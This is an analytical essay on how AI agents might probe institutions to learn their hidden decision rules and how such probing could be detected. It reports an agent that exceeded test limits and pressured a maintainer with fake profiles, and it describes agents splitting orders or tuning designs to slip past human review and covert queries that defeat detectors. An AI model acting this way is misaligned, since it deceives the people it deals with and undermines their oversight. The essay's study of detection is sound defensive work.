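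This is a clearer example of an agent probing on its own initiative than any of the visa or police forms, although the model was testing its surroundings, not an institution's rule. It also shows that an agent inclined to continue with a task may misread a result that means it should stop. The bisection example leaves out this weakness because the purchasing agent has nothing to gain from misreading whether an order cleared.

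The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise's intended limits in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The office of US Representative Casar describes a run in which the agent used fake online profiles to pressure the person monitoring a software project into accepting malicious code. The agent was trying to change that person's decision. It would have been mapping a decision rule if it had submitted a range of changes to learn which ones the person accepted.

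The absence of a documented case is only weak evidence that agents aren't probing institutions for their decision rules. Cable and colleagues searched records of web addresses that had passed through two public services, and an order placed through a supplier's private portal would not appear in those records. The cases Anthropic reported involved software flaws, sensitive forms, restricted data and evaded limits. Five ordinary orders for bearings would not fit any of those categories.

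The institutions provide little extra evidence. Philadelphia police held the false tip about a murder for 81 days without learning that an AI had written it. The bearing supplier would have had even less reason to examine a $9,400 order closely.

Another, more reassuring explanation is that the agents in these cases had little use for a human decision rule. A benchmark question has a fixed answer, usually in a database that responds at once. The runs in Anthropic's break-ins lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would be too short to wait for most visa decisions and then try again. An agent that exists only for one such task would also have no later application in which to use what it learned.

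A company's purchasing agent may deal with the same supplier every week for a year. It has time to wait for answers, can keep notes and benefits from knowing which orders the supplier's account manager stops to check. If it is also persistent in Anthropic's sense, it has a reason to look for ways around her checks. None of the cases made public so far involved an agent in that position.

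## Can a system built without knowledge of institutions acquire it by probing?

The agents in these cases knew a lot about people before they sent any requests, because developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing. Some safety researchers have proposed leaving that knowledge out. A *domain-restricted system* is an AI system that developers build with knowledge of one technical field, such as chemistry or structural engineering, and little or no knowledge of people and institutions. It could design a drug or a bridge, but it would know little that could help it manipulate the people who check its designs.

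### Why leave people out?

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, give several reasons to avoid systems that model human judgement, including the risk of manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can infer which mistakes its overseers will make and which loopholes they will overlook. They think such a system is only a small step from one that manipulates people, so an ordinary programming error could turn one into the other.

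Another reason is that models of humans make a system's work harder to check. Suppose an AI system plans a city's public transport, and officials review the plans. Half the plans are good, and the officials approve 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. About 90% of approved plans are good. If the system learns what officials like and gets 60% of its bad plans approved, that figure falls to 61%.

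A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a model only on problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would inspect the model's internal workings to check that it reasons only about those subjects. Such a model could still be very valuable, since work on protein folding, for example, requires no theory of human behaviour. But a powerful STEM model might still pursue goals that conflict with human interests, or build other models that do reason about people. It would also help little in making later AI systems safe, because that work involves reasoning about people.

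Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their arguments decisive. They acknowledge that it is hard to turn a useful task into a precise specification that doesn't depend on human preferences, and that even abstract tasks reveal something about the people who set them. Engineering data contains many such traces. For example, a technical drawing usually has a box with the initials of the people who drew, checked and approved it. A system trained on a million drawings would learn that most of them have a second set of initials, though it might not learn why.

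Keeping a system ignorant of people can also conflict with supervising it closely. If people inspect the system's reasoning and correct it, the system is likely to learn about them to satisfy them. The same problem arises when the system sends its designs to an outside institution and learns which ones the institution accepts.

### What 200 submissions could reveal

Suppose a restricted system designs metal brackets. It knows about alloys, loads and cracks, but its training data contained no text about people. Every working day for 40 weeks, it sends one design to a test laboratory. The laboratory makes the bracket, tests it and reports a pass or a fail, usually on the same day. Sometimes an engineer studies the drawing first, and the result arrives a week later.

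The engineer studies every design with a wall thinner than 2 mm, because thin walls can have casting flaws that a test of one bracket may miss. For other designs, she uses her judgement. On Fridays, a more cautious colleague takes her place. The system knows none of this, but after 200 submissions its log contains the following pattern:

| Designs | Submitted | Delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Walls under 2 mm | 40 | 40 |
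| Thicker walls, Fridays | 32 | 12 |
| Thicker walls, other days | 128 | 13 |

The system can use its engineering knowledge to calculate each bracket's strength and predict most of the passes and failures. It can't predict the delays from strength, because strong brackets with thin walls are delayed just as often as weak ones. This helps it see that something else causes the delays. If the walls vary evenly between 1 mm and 6 mm, the log is enough to locate the 2 mm limit to within about a tenth of a millimetre.

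The laboratory also delayed 38% of the thicker designs on Fridays, compared with 10% on other days. If the day made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance about once in 2,000 tries. The pattern would stand out even if the system had already checked 20 irrelevant features. The system could find it without knowing what a Friday is, because even in a log with no dates, it could notice that every fifth submission was delayed more often.

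If its developers reward it for quick passes, the system may now make its walls 2.01 mm thick and hold Friday's design until Monday. The delay does little harm. The change in thickness, however, lets brackets avoid the engineer's check, which the system has learned to do without any information that reviewers exist. A 2.01 mm wall is almost as likely to hide a flaw as a 1.99 mm wall.

### What it could not learn

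Each submission has four possible outcomes, because the bracket passes or fails and the result is prompt or late. One submission therefore provides at most two bits of information, and all 200 provide at most 400 bits, equivalent to about 50 characters of plain text. Much of this information is about brackets.

The system could not tell from the log that the Friday delays come from a person. They could just as well come from a testing machine that needs maintenance every fifth day. If the system was counting submissions, a public holiday would shift the pattern by a day, and the system would have to work out the new pattern from scratch. It also could not anticipate that the delays might stop when the cautious colleague retired. A general-purpose agent would know about working weeks, holidays and retirement, and could guess much of this as soon as it noticed the delays.

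The system also can't learn the effect of something it never varies. A general-purpose agent might try sending the engineer a friendly covering letter, or falsely telling her that another laboratory had already passed the bracket. The restricted system has no reason to think of either, and nothing in its 200 results suggests that they would work.

A system that knows nothing about offices also has more trouble ruling out coincidences. Twenty features can form 1,140 combinations of three. If the system tested them all, it would have roughly a four in ten chance of finding at least one meaningless pattern as striking as the Friday delays. A person would try the day of the week early and ignore most of the other features.

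The system could learn much more from written comments, if it were able to read them. If the laboratory replied, "Dave didn't like the corner radius, so he'll look again on Monday," the system could connect a delay to a name, an opinion and a working schedule. After 200 such comments, its developers could no longer credibly say that it knew nothing about reviewers.

### Can current models find rules by acting?

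The bracket example assumes that the system is good at finding patterns. The clearest recent evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that test whether an AI system can discover unknown rules by acting (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action. It gets no instructions, so it must work out what the actions do and what counts as winning.

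A system's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions it takes compared with people who were also new to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio of people's actions to the system's, so a system that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for that level. Because extra actions lower the score, ARC-AGI-3 is a fairly good guide to probing an institution, where each request takes time or money.

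Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose quickly in 2026. In March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between actions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the games' rules in a compact notation of its own.

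TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that a later version became the first model to score 100%, in November. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) notes that this result also required a special set-up. The best models are by now clearly good at discovering rules in these games. The ability isn't confined to the largest companies. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, and that the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

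It is less clear how much of this ability a restricted system would have. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so knowledge of offices doesn't directly help a player. But the models that did well were trained on text about almost everything, including how scientists design experiments. The foundation argued in its paper that AI models reason well only in fields where they already have a lot of knowledge. If that is right, a system with knowledge only of brackets may be poor at investigating anything else.

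An older result suggests that broad knowledge isn't always necessary. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a program that explores the games systematically without any training. It records the situations it has reached and selects which actions to try next. On an early version of the test, it solved a median of 30 out of 52 levels, far more than agents built on the leading language models of the time.

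Such a program would do worse at the laboratory than in a game. It can try a game's actions almost freely and recognise when it is back in a situation it has seen before. The bracket system gets one result a day, and it can't tell from the log whether the same engineer is on duty.

The games are also more predictable than the laboratory. ARC Prize points out that their goals are fixed and their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a frequent critic of claims about language models, calls the model's results impressive but says nobody knows how robust the ability is. He expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks. AdaExploreBench is closer to the bracket example, and no model came near a perfect score on it.

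The games also differ from the laboratory in that their designers assume players can recognise when an object acts with intent, which they consider part of the basic knowledge all people share. The designers of a domain-restricted system may want to leave this ability out. A system without it could still discover that Fridays are slow, but would have trouble working out that somebody was making a decision.

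### What memory adds

Much of the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 came from letting models remember what they had done. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, which are easier than the private ones. The foundation's software deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest parts of a game's record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

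OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead of losing it. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score on these games to 95.35% with Schema, the harness that has a model write its guess at the rules as a program. They ran the model again on games where it did badly and kept the better result, so the figure somewhat overstates its performance. But the size of the increase suggests that a model's failure to find a rule may result from how its developers run it.

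These experiments concern memory within a single game. A system that works with an institution for months also needs *persistent memory*, information that survives from one job to the next. Suppose the bracket system loses its log every weekend. A week in which only Friday's design is delayed is about three times as likely if the Friday pattern is real as if delays fall evenly across the week. One such week is weak evidence, and the system loses it before it can collect more. A log of all 40 weeks would show almost certainly whether the pattern is real.

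Deleting the log may not be enough, because developers can preserve the same information in other ways. If they retrain the system on the laboratory's results, it can learn the 2 mm limit without any notes. They can also preserve the information by accident, for example by starting each new job from the brackets that passed most quickly in the past. Within a few rounds, nearly all the designs would have walls thicker than 2 mm, even though no copy of the system has a record of the delays.

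### Would it explore without being asked?

On ARC-AGI-3, the foundation told the models that they were playing a game and that their goal was to win, but did not tell them to explore. They explored anyway, presumably because they couldn't win without finding out how the games worked. A system that can't get any brackets accepted would have a similar reason to experiment.

A system whose brackets usually pass has less reason to experiment. Whether experimenting is worthwhile then depends on how developers reward the system. Suppose an experimental design causes one delay and has a 10% chance of revealing a change that prevents one delay in every eight later designs. On average, the experiment prevents more delays than it causes only if more than 80 designs remain. If the developers reward the system for its total success over 200 designs, training will tend to encourage such experiments in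 the first 120 or so. If they reward it for each design separately, and the system gives no weight to later designs, it has nothing to gain from experimenting.

Training can also teach a system to please whoever grades it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. If developers use the laboratory's verdicts as grades, the bracket system could similarly learn to design to suit the laboratory's habits. Mowshowitz's observation is one commentator's impression of one model, and it concerns how the model seeks approval, not whether it explores. The earlier finding that agents often stop exploring too soon suggests that the system might stop probing before it learned those habits.

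The bracket system can learn without exploring, though. It sent all 200 designs as part of its normal work, and the log still showed the thickness limit and the Friday delays. Developers who train a system not to experiment must still decide what it may learn from ordinary results.

### Can limits on feedback rescue the idea?

The argument that withholding knowledge of institutions fails is strongest for simple rules. A system can find a threshold with only about ten well-chosen requests, and it can use that threshold without understanding why anyone set it. Its ignorance of people then wouldn't be enough to stop it from avoiding its developers' checks.

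They can make this much harder by changing what the system sees. Suppose the laboratory sends every result exactly two weeks after it receives the design. The log then shows no differences in delay, and so no trace of the thickness limit or the cautious colleague. The system still learns which brackets are strong enough, but it has to wait two weeks for each result.

*Batched feedback* reduces the information further. The laboratory could take designs in groups of 20 and report only how many passed. Each group has 21 possible answers, or about 4.4 bits, so 200 designs would reveal at most 44 bits instead of 400. A system could still test one particular design by grouping it with 19 that were certain to pass. This would give it ten clear answers from 200 submissions, which is enough for a bisection. But the system could find only rules that affect whether a bracket passes, and the developers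 want it to learn most of those.

Batching also makes the system worse at its job, because batched results don't show which brackets failed. An engineer at the developer's company could avoid this problem by reading the laboratory's reports and passing on only physical measurements, such as the load at which each bracket broke and where the crack began. These measurements would help the system more than a plain "failed" and reveal almost nothing about who reviewed the drawing. The engineer would have to report the same measurements in the same format every time, because any choice she made about what to include would give the system information about her.

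Some pressure to please reviewers would remain even then. Kumar and Garrabrant describe how people who find a flawed design reject it, adjust the system and try again. Over many rounds, this favours versions of the system whose flaws the reviewers don't notice. But Kumar and Garrabrant expect the effect to be much weaker than when a system itself aims for approval, because people adjust the system far less often than a system revises its own designs.

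With limits like these, leaving information about people out of a system's training still seems useful, especially for preventing deception. A system that sees only breaking loads is unlikely to learn how to write a misleading letter to an engineer. The restriction would be much less useful if a developer connected the system directly to the laboratory's website, let it read every message and timestamp, and retrained it each month on the designs that passed fastest.

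## What separates probing from ordinary variation in a task?

The bracket system learned the laboratory's habits from designs it had good reason to send, so the laboratory saw nothing unusual. An agent that sends probes can be almost as hard to detect. Suppose a café owner asks a bank for $50,000 to refit her kitchen, and the bank turns her down. She asks for $25,000, enough for a new oven, and the bank agrees. Then her brother offers to pay a quarter of the original bill, so she applies for the other $37,500.

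An agent using bisection to find the bank's limit could ask for the same three amounts in the same order. The purchasing agent's search for a $37,000 threshold began with these amounts. The resemblance is unsurprising because people who haggle often split the difference, as bisection does. The bank can't tell the café owner from the agent by the amounts alone, so it has to look at what else they do.

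### Signs of probing and their innocent explanations

An agent that wants to know why an outcome changed tends to submit applications that differ in only one feature, so that it can isolate the cause. But an honest applicant who reopens a saved form also changes only the answer that caused the refusal. The direction of the change is more informative. An engineer whose bracket failed because of a thin wall will make the wall thicker, while a prober may also make an accepted wall thinner to find the thinnest one that will be accepted. An engineer might also thin an accepted wall to save metal, however, so the direction doesn't prove that an agent is probing.

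Requests may also cluster near a threshold. In a bisection, they approach it from both sides, and the gap between successive requests roughly halves each time. A customer who already knows the threshold and wants to avoid review will stay just below it. Legitimate orders can also fall there, such as a pallet of bearings that costs $9,300.

An agent that keeps asking after it has what it needs looks suspicious, but a supplier seldom knows how many bearings a factory needs. The factory's agent may order more because a machine broke down, or it may resend an order because it lost its connection before the confirmation arrived. Resent orders are usually identical to the original, whereas probes vary.

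A prober may let an approved loan lapse because it wanted only the lender's answer. A home buyer who collects offers from three lenders will also let two of them lapse. Futures traders told the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2013), that they sometimes order more than they need, to be sure of covering a delivery, and then cancel the rest.

Conflicting facts are another sign of probing, because an agent that tests how a bank treats income has to state several incomes. But an honest applicant may also state two incomes because she changed jobs, or because one form asked for income before tax and the other after. AI agents also sometimes invent an answer just to complete a form, as the model behind the false homicide tip apparently did. Invented incomes look more like probing when they rise in even steps and nothing else changes.

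Finally, a prober's later requests depend on earlier answers. *United States v. Taylor* (2d Cir. 2016), a federal appeals court decision, describes an earlier case in which a man named Gibbons asked his bank for a single check for more than $52,000. When the bank told him that it had to report cash transactions above $10,000, he asked for six checks instead, each below that amount.

Honest people also change their requests in response to answers, as the café owner did when she halved hers, but she asks for whatever is most likely to get her a kitchen. A prober chooses the amount whose answer it can least predict, so after an approval it asks for more, when most borrowers would take the money.

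### Weighing a sequence of requests

None of these signs is conclusive, but the bank can work out how much a sequence of requests should change its opinion. The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(sequence if the sender is probing) / P(sequence if the sender is doing ordinary business)

A ratio of 10 means the sequence is ten times as probable from a prober as from an ordinary customer. A ratio of 1 means the sequence is no evidence either way. To get the odds that the sender is probing, the bank multiplies the ratio by the odds it would have given before seeing any requests.

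The bank can calculate the ratio one request at a time. It can leave out its own answers, because it would have refused $50,000 to a prober and a café owner alike. The figures below are invented:

| Request | Chance if probing | Chance in ordinary business | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 to begin with | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| $25,000 after a refusal | 80% | 10% | 8 |
| $37,500 after an approval | 80% | 2% | 40 |

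The ratio for the whole sequence is 10 × 8 × 40, or 3,200. If only one applicant in 10,000 is a prober, this ratio raises the odds that the café owner is probing from 1:9,999 to about 1:3. That is a 24% probability, so the owner is still more likely to be honest than not.

A fourth request could show whether the applicant is probing. If the bank refuses $37,500, an agent using bisection would next try $31,250. Perhaps one honest applicant in 1,000 would ask for exactly that amount, which gives a ratio of 800 for this request alone and makes probing almost certain. A careful agent can avoid such amounts by asking only for whole thousands, and it can still find the limit to within $1,000 in seven requests. If one honest applicant in 50 would ask for $31,000 as the fourth request, the ratio for that request falls from 800 to 40.

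The bank can also overstate the evidence of probing if it multiplies the likelihood ratios for signs that have the same cause. Suppose a builder raises his quote, so his customer asks the bank for a different amount, lets the old approval lapse and states a new cost for the project. If each of these signs is five times as likely from a prober as from an ordinary customer, multiplying the ratios gives 125, even though the higher quote explains all three.

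### Ordinary business has to come first

The result depends largely on the column for ordinary business, which the bank can fill in only if it knows how its customers behave. Suppose its loan officers advise everyone they turn down to ask for half, and to come back if they find part of the money elsewhere. Perhaps 60% of refused applicants now ask for half, and 30% of those return for $37,500. The ratio for the whole sequence then drops from 3,200 to about 36, and the chance that the café owner is a prober falls from 24% to less than half a percent, even though she has made the same requests.

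The same sign can also be stronger evidence of probing at one institution than at another. If every honest home buyer gets three mortgage approvals and uses one, two thirds of honest approvals lapse, so even a prober who lets every approval lapse does so only 1.5 times as often as an honest buyer. At a supplier whose ordinary customers cancel 2% of their orders, a prober who cancels every order does so 50 times as often as they do.

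In *Taylor*, part of the outcome depended on the defendant's ordinary business. Dewey Taylor owned a liquor store in Buffalo that dealt mainly in cash. On seven occasions over 20 months, he made two or three separate deposits that together exceeded $10,000. A jury convicted him of structuring, the crime of splitting cash transactions to keep a bank from reporting them.

The Second Circuit looked at the rest of his banking. In the same period, he had made 17 single deposits above the $10,000 threshold, including two of $10,100, and some were within days of the alleged structuring. He had also usually handed his split deposits to the same teller within seconds or minutes, at a credit union whose policy was to add such deposits together and report them. The court reversed the structuring convictions but upheld a separate one for conspiring to sell cocaine.

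Taylor's deposits were weak evidence because they were fairly normal for a business that handled a lot of cash, and they were an odd way to avoid a report. A likelihood ratio accounts for both facts, unlike a detector that only counts deposits adding up to slightly more than $10,000.

AI agents may change what counts as ordinary. A person who needs bearings might ask three suppliers for a quote and ignore two of them, while an agent can just as easily ask 50 and ignore 49. A supplier that judges the agent by human buying habits will see a customer that almost never buys, and may wrongly conclude that it is probing.

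### How courts infer purpose

When illegal and innocent conduct look alike, US law can distinguish them by making purpose part of the crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* applies only to people who act "for the purpose of evading" a reporting rule, and sets a penalty of up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. Under the Second Circuit's *United States v. Macpherson* (2005), prosecutors must prove that the defendant structured transactions, knew about the reporting rule, and intended to avoid the report. Since Congress changed the law in 1994, they have not had to prove that the defendant knew structuring was illegal.

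William MacPherson, a New York police officer, deposited $258,100 in cash in less than four months. He made 32 deposits, none above $10,000 and 23 of them between $9,000 and $9,200. On six days he went to three different banks and deposited $9,000 at each. The prosecution had no direct evidence of what he knew or intended. The trial judge thought the case too weak and overturned the jury's guilty verdict, but the appeals court restored it.

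The judges reasoned from the trouble MacPherson had taken to make many small deposits. Such deposits would have made sense if the money had been income that arrived a little at a time, but the evidence suggested that he had held the cash for years to keep it out of reach of someone who was suing him. He could have deposited it all at once, and the reporting rule was the obvious reason not to. He had probably learned of the rule earlier, when his bank reported four large withdrawals. A manager who had handled one of them testified that she always filled in the reporting form with the customer sitting across the desk.

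Prosecutors can win a structuring conviction with fewer than 32 deposits. FinCEN's *Jury Convicts Defendant of Structuring, No Illicit Origin of Funds Alleged* describes a conviction for two transactions on a single day. The defendant had also made transactions of between $5,000 and nearly $10,000 at different branches over several weeks, which made those two harder to explain innocently.

A supplier could apply the same reasoning. When the purchasing agent split $28,000 of bearings into three orders, the factory had to unload three deliveries and pay three invoices. If neither the factory's storage space nor its budget explains the split, the agent was probably avoiding the account manager's review.

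Spoofing raises the same question about a trader's orders. A federal statute, 7 USC 6c, defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". In the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), a trader commissioned software that placed a small order he wanted filled, then much larger orders on the other side of the market to push the price his way. The software cancelled the large orders once the small one traded. Each round of buying and selling took about two thirds of a second, and he made $1.4 million in ten weeks.

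On one exchange, 52% of Coscia's small orders were filled, compared with 0.5% of his large ones. An official at the exchange testified that most traders each place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia's average order was about 16 times the size of his average completed trade, while for other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

The court also had testimony from Coscia's programmer that Coscia wanted the software to act "like a decoy". The software cancelled the large orders if they began to fill, which makes little sense if a trader wants to complete them. The Seventh Circuit upheld his conviction.

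Traders can cancel orders without spoofing. Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge* explains that the court distinguished spoofing from orders that a trader plans to cancel in certain conditions but would complete in others. Some commenters told the CFTC that lawful trading could be "objectively indistinguishable" from spoofing unless the rule required an intent to manipulate. The CFTC rejected that requirement, but it does require more than recklessness. It considers market conditions and the trader's pattern of orders, and says that a single order can be enough if the trader had the required intent.

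Neither law makes it a crime to find out where a threshold is. The structuring law applies to people who use what they know to avoid a report, and the spoofing law applies to orders on regulated exchanges. The traders who sent small test orders in the futures market completed real trades, and the purchasing agent avoided only a supplier's private rule. A supplier that objects to probing would have to forbid it in its terms of business, and would then have the same difficulty proving purpose.

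### What would show an agent's purpose?

Coscia's programmer could explain why the software cancelled orders because he had written the rule that made it do so. Nobody writes such a rule for an agent built on a language model. Its behavior depends on its training, its instructions and what it has read during the task, and each of these can provide some evidence of why it acted as it did.

An agent's instructions are the clearest evidence of probing when they mention the rule. If a manager told the agent to find the supplier's review limit, there is little doubt that its requests were probes. But an instruction to get bearings by Friday at the lowest price is equally consistent with testing the limit and not testing it.

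The agent's reasoning records may show whether a request was a probe. A note such as "try $37,500 to narrow down the limit" would clearly show that an otherwise ambiguous application was one. Records can also show what the agent knew, whereas prosecutors had to infer MacPherson's knowledge from a bank manager's habits. If the agent's log contains an earlier message about the $10,000 limit, the agent had that information when it placed its $9,300 orders.

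Reasoning records can also be misleading. A model may leave out a consideration that affected its choice, or give a respectable reason for something it would have done anyway. An agent, like an experienced buyer, can place a well-chosen test order without writing about limits. A note that reveals an intent to probe is therefore much stronger evidence of probing than the lack of one is evidence against it.

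Like the bracket system, a purchasing agent has more reason to run tests if its developers reward it during training for a whole year's orders together rather than for each order separately. Knowing how the agent was rewarded doesn't show what any particular order was for, but it should change the supplier's starting odds that the agent is testing, before the supplier applies the likelihood ratio to any orders.

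Developers can also run an experiment that courts cannot run on people, by placing copies of the same agent in a simulated version of the job and telling half of them the supplier's limit. Suppose that 40 of the 100 copies that don't know the limit order more bearings than the factory needs, compared with two of the 100 that do. Most of the extra orders must then be connected to not knowing the limit. The developers could also tell the agent that the supplier will reply only after the job is over. If the extra orders then disappear, the agent was placing them to learn from the supplier's replies.

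This experiment directly tests how different a request would have been if the sender could learn nothing from the answer. It needs the same model, instructions and history as the original job. The supplier usually has none of these and would have to ask the customer or the developer, either of whom may have reasons to refuse. The experiment may also fail if the agent recognises the simulation and behaves differently.

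Even a complete record may not identify anyone who had the purpose. The structuring law applies only to someone who knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it. If an agent splits deposits on its own initiative, a user who never reads its log may have neither the knowledge nor the intent. That defense is weaker if she read the log and left the agent running. MacPherson and Coscia both chose their own schemes, so their cases don't settle whether a user is liable for a scheme her agent chose.

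### A limit on what watching requests can achieve

A bank that sees only the requests will provably miss some probing. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) imagine a biologist whose laboratory is open to everyone. She wants to choose experiments that let her learn which molecules bind to a protein, while onlookers who see every experiment and result learn almost nothing.

For certain rules, a learner can provably choose queries that, together with their answers, look like randomly picked cases to any observer with realistic computing power. Such an observer learns no more than it could from random cases, and can't tell what sort of rule the learner was looking for.

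*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) examines detectors that look for model extraction in a client's queries. A good detector should let honest clients use the model freely and stop those who are copying it. The paper proves that no efficient detector can do both for models that amount to decision trees of reasonable size. The paper's attack doesn't need to base any query on earlier answers, so a detector that looks for adaptive requests wouldn't catch it.

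Both proofs assume that a problem called Learning Parity with Noise is hard. A parity rule checks whether an odd number of the yes-or-no features in a hidden set are true. The problem is to find the hidden set from random cases when some of the answers are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient method exists when there are many features, but nobody has proved it.

A detector's likelihood ratio may therefore be well defined but impossible to use. The hidden queries are more probable from a prober than from an honest client, and an observer with unlimited computing time could calculate by how much. A practical detector can't do that calculation, so it can't reliably tell a prober from an honest client.

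The two main kinds of rule the result covers are noisy parity rules and decision trees. No bank decides loans by parity, but many institutions use something like a decision tree, a flowchart of questions such as whether the applicant has a job and, if so, whether the loan exceeds $20,000. The number of questions may grow with the number of features on the form, but only at a moderate rate.

The result adds nothing for a simple dollar threshold, which anyone can find from enough random orders. Canetti and Karchmer point out that their guarantee is meaningful only for rules that are hard to learn from random cases, since observers can always learn the easier rules that way themselves. An agent can still disguise its search for a threshold by sending only orders of the sizes its factory normally needs, but it then needs far more orders than it would with bisection.

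There are also reasons to doubt that the result would protect a prober at a real bank. It concerns what happens as the number of features grows, but with only 20 yes-or-no features, there are about a million possible parity rules, few enough for a computer to check them all.

In the original proof for decision trees, the learner's queries also imitate requests in which every feature is set at random, as if by a coin toss. A loan application filled in this way might describe the applicant as both retired and still at school, which a bank would notice. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* allows some answers to be more common than others, but only for rules that depend on very few features, and each answer must still be independent of the rest. In real applications the answers are related. People with higher incomes, for example,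 tend to ask for larger loans. The proofs leave open whether a prober could imitate those patterns as well.

An agent that can query several institutions may not need the assumption about hard problems. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers achieved a form of covert learning without it by giving the learner several sources to query. A bank whose branches apply the same rule but don't compare records might be exposed in a similar way.

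The limit applies only to detectors that judge the requests themselves. A bank can also phone the employer named on a form, check that the applicant exists, or ask the café owner for her builder's quote.

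## How well do detection methods work?

A bank that has to judge applications from the applications alone can borrow methods from companies that sell access to machine-learning models. Some of these companies' customers send thousands of queries to copy a model or to find an image that it misclassifies. Researchers have spent about a decade building detectors for both kinds of attack. Nearly all of these detectors are *stateful*, meaning they judge a request together with earlier ones. They differ in what they store and what they compare.

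### Looking for near-identical requests

Someone who wants a model to misclassify a picture usually starts with an ordinary photograph, changes it slightly, checks the model's answer and changes it again. This produces thousands of nearly identical pictures. Blacklight, a detector from 2022, samples short strips of pixels from each picture, converts each strip into a code and stores the codes in one database for all customers. It flags a new picture that shares many codes with earlier pictures.

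Harmless pictures can be nearly identical too, such as stills from a security camera. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, therefore added a second check. Their detector works in two stages:

1. It groups similar pictures much as Blacklight does, but rounds the pixel values more coarsely and adds a secret random element, so that a sender can't easily work out what counts as similar.
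2. Once a group contains 15 pictures, it takes the model's confidence in its answer to each one, in order of arrival, and tests whether each value depends on the ones before it.

An attacker bases each picture on the model's earlier answers, so the model's confidence tends to drift as the attack goes on. For camera stills, the model's confidence goes up and down without a pattern.

Lee and colleagues tested their detector and another, Blacklight, on two image collections, using 100 attack sequences and 300 harmless ones for each collection. Every sequence was 50 pictures long. Their detector flagged every attack and none of the harmless sequences. Blacklight with its recommended settings also flagged every attack, but it flagged almost two thirds of the harmless sequences too. After the researchers tuned it, Blacklight flagged none of the harmless sequences but caught only 53% of the attacks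 on one collection and 41% on the other.

In a more realistic test, the researchers hid attacks among 7,000 harmless pictures. The new detector caught at least 98% of the attack pictures, and at most 9% of the pictures it flagged were harmless. On average, it needed about 20 pictures to spot an attack on one collection and 45 on the other, which is early because these attacks can take more than 20,000 queries to succeed. But the purchasing agent needed only ten orders to find a $37,000 limit, so its search would be over before the second stage began.

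At a building office, this method could also mistake ordinary applicants for probers. An architect whose plan is refused sends a corrected version, and each version comes closer to approval. Her drafts are similar and their results follow a trend, so both stages would flag her. The second stage also needs a score for each request. A bank that uses credit scores has one, but an office that only approves or refuses requests would have much less to analyse.

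### Counting requests near the limit

Bisection also concentrates requests near a decision boundary. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) adapts a detection method from digital watermarking, which hides a mark in a picture or recording to show who owns it. People who want to remove the mark search for the point at which software stops recognising it, and this takes an unusual number of queries close to that point. The adapted method sets a "security margin" around each boundary in a decision tree, narrow enough that few ordinary queries should fall inside it, and looks for customers whose queries keep landing there.

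Suppose the supplier sets a margin of $1,000 on either side of its $37,000 limit. If ordinary orders are spread evenly up to $100,000, 2% of them fall inside the margin. Three of the first eight orders in the agent's bisection fall inside it. An ordinary customer would place at least three there in about one of every 2,400 sets of eight orders. But after the eighth order, the agent already knows the limit to within $400. Lee and colleagues make a similar objection to a 2022 detector that counts pictures the model can barely classify. They argue that an attacker is already close to success by the time its queries reach the boundary.

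Honest requests can also cluster near a decision boundary, such as plans for extensions of exactly four metres in a town that fully reviews anything longer. Looking for such clusters also requires the institution to know where its boundary is. When an account manager uses judgement to decide which orders to check, the supplier can't calculate how close an order came to needing a check.

### Tracing how requests derive from one another

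A detector can also reconstruct which request led to which. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new picture to the most similar earlier one, unless the two are no more alike than unrelated pictures often are. It then adds up the strength of the links in each connected group and picks out groups with unusually high totals. Finally, a small neural network checks the pattern of links. An attacker typically sends a burst of variants of one picture, moves to a better starting point and sends another burst, so the links form a tree.

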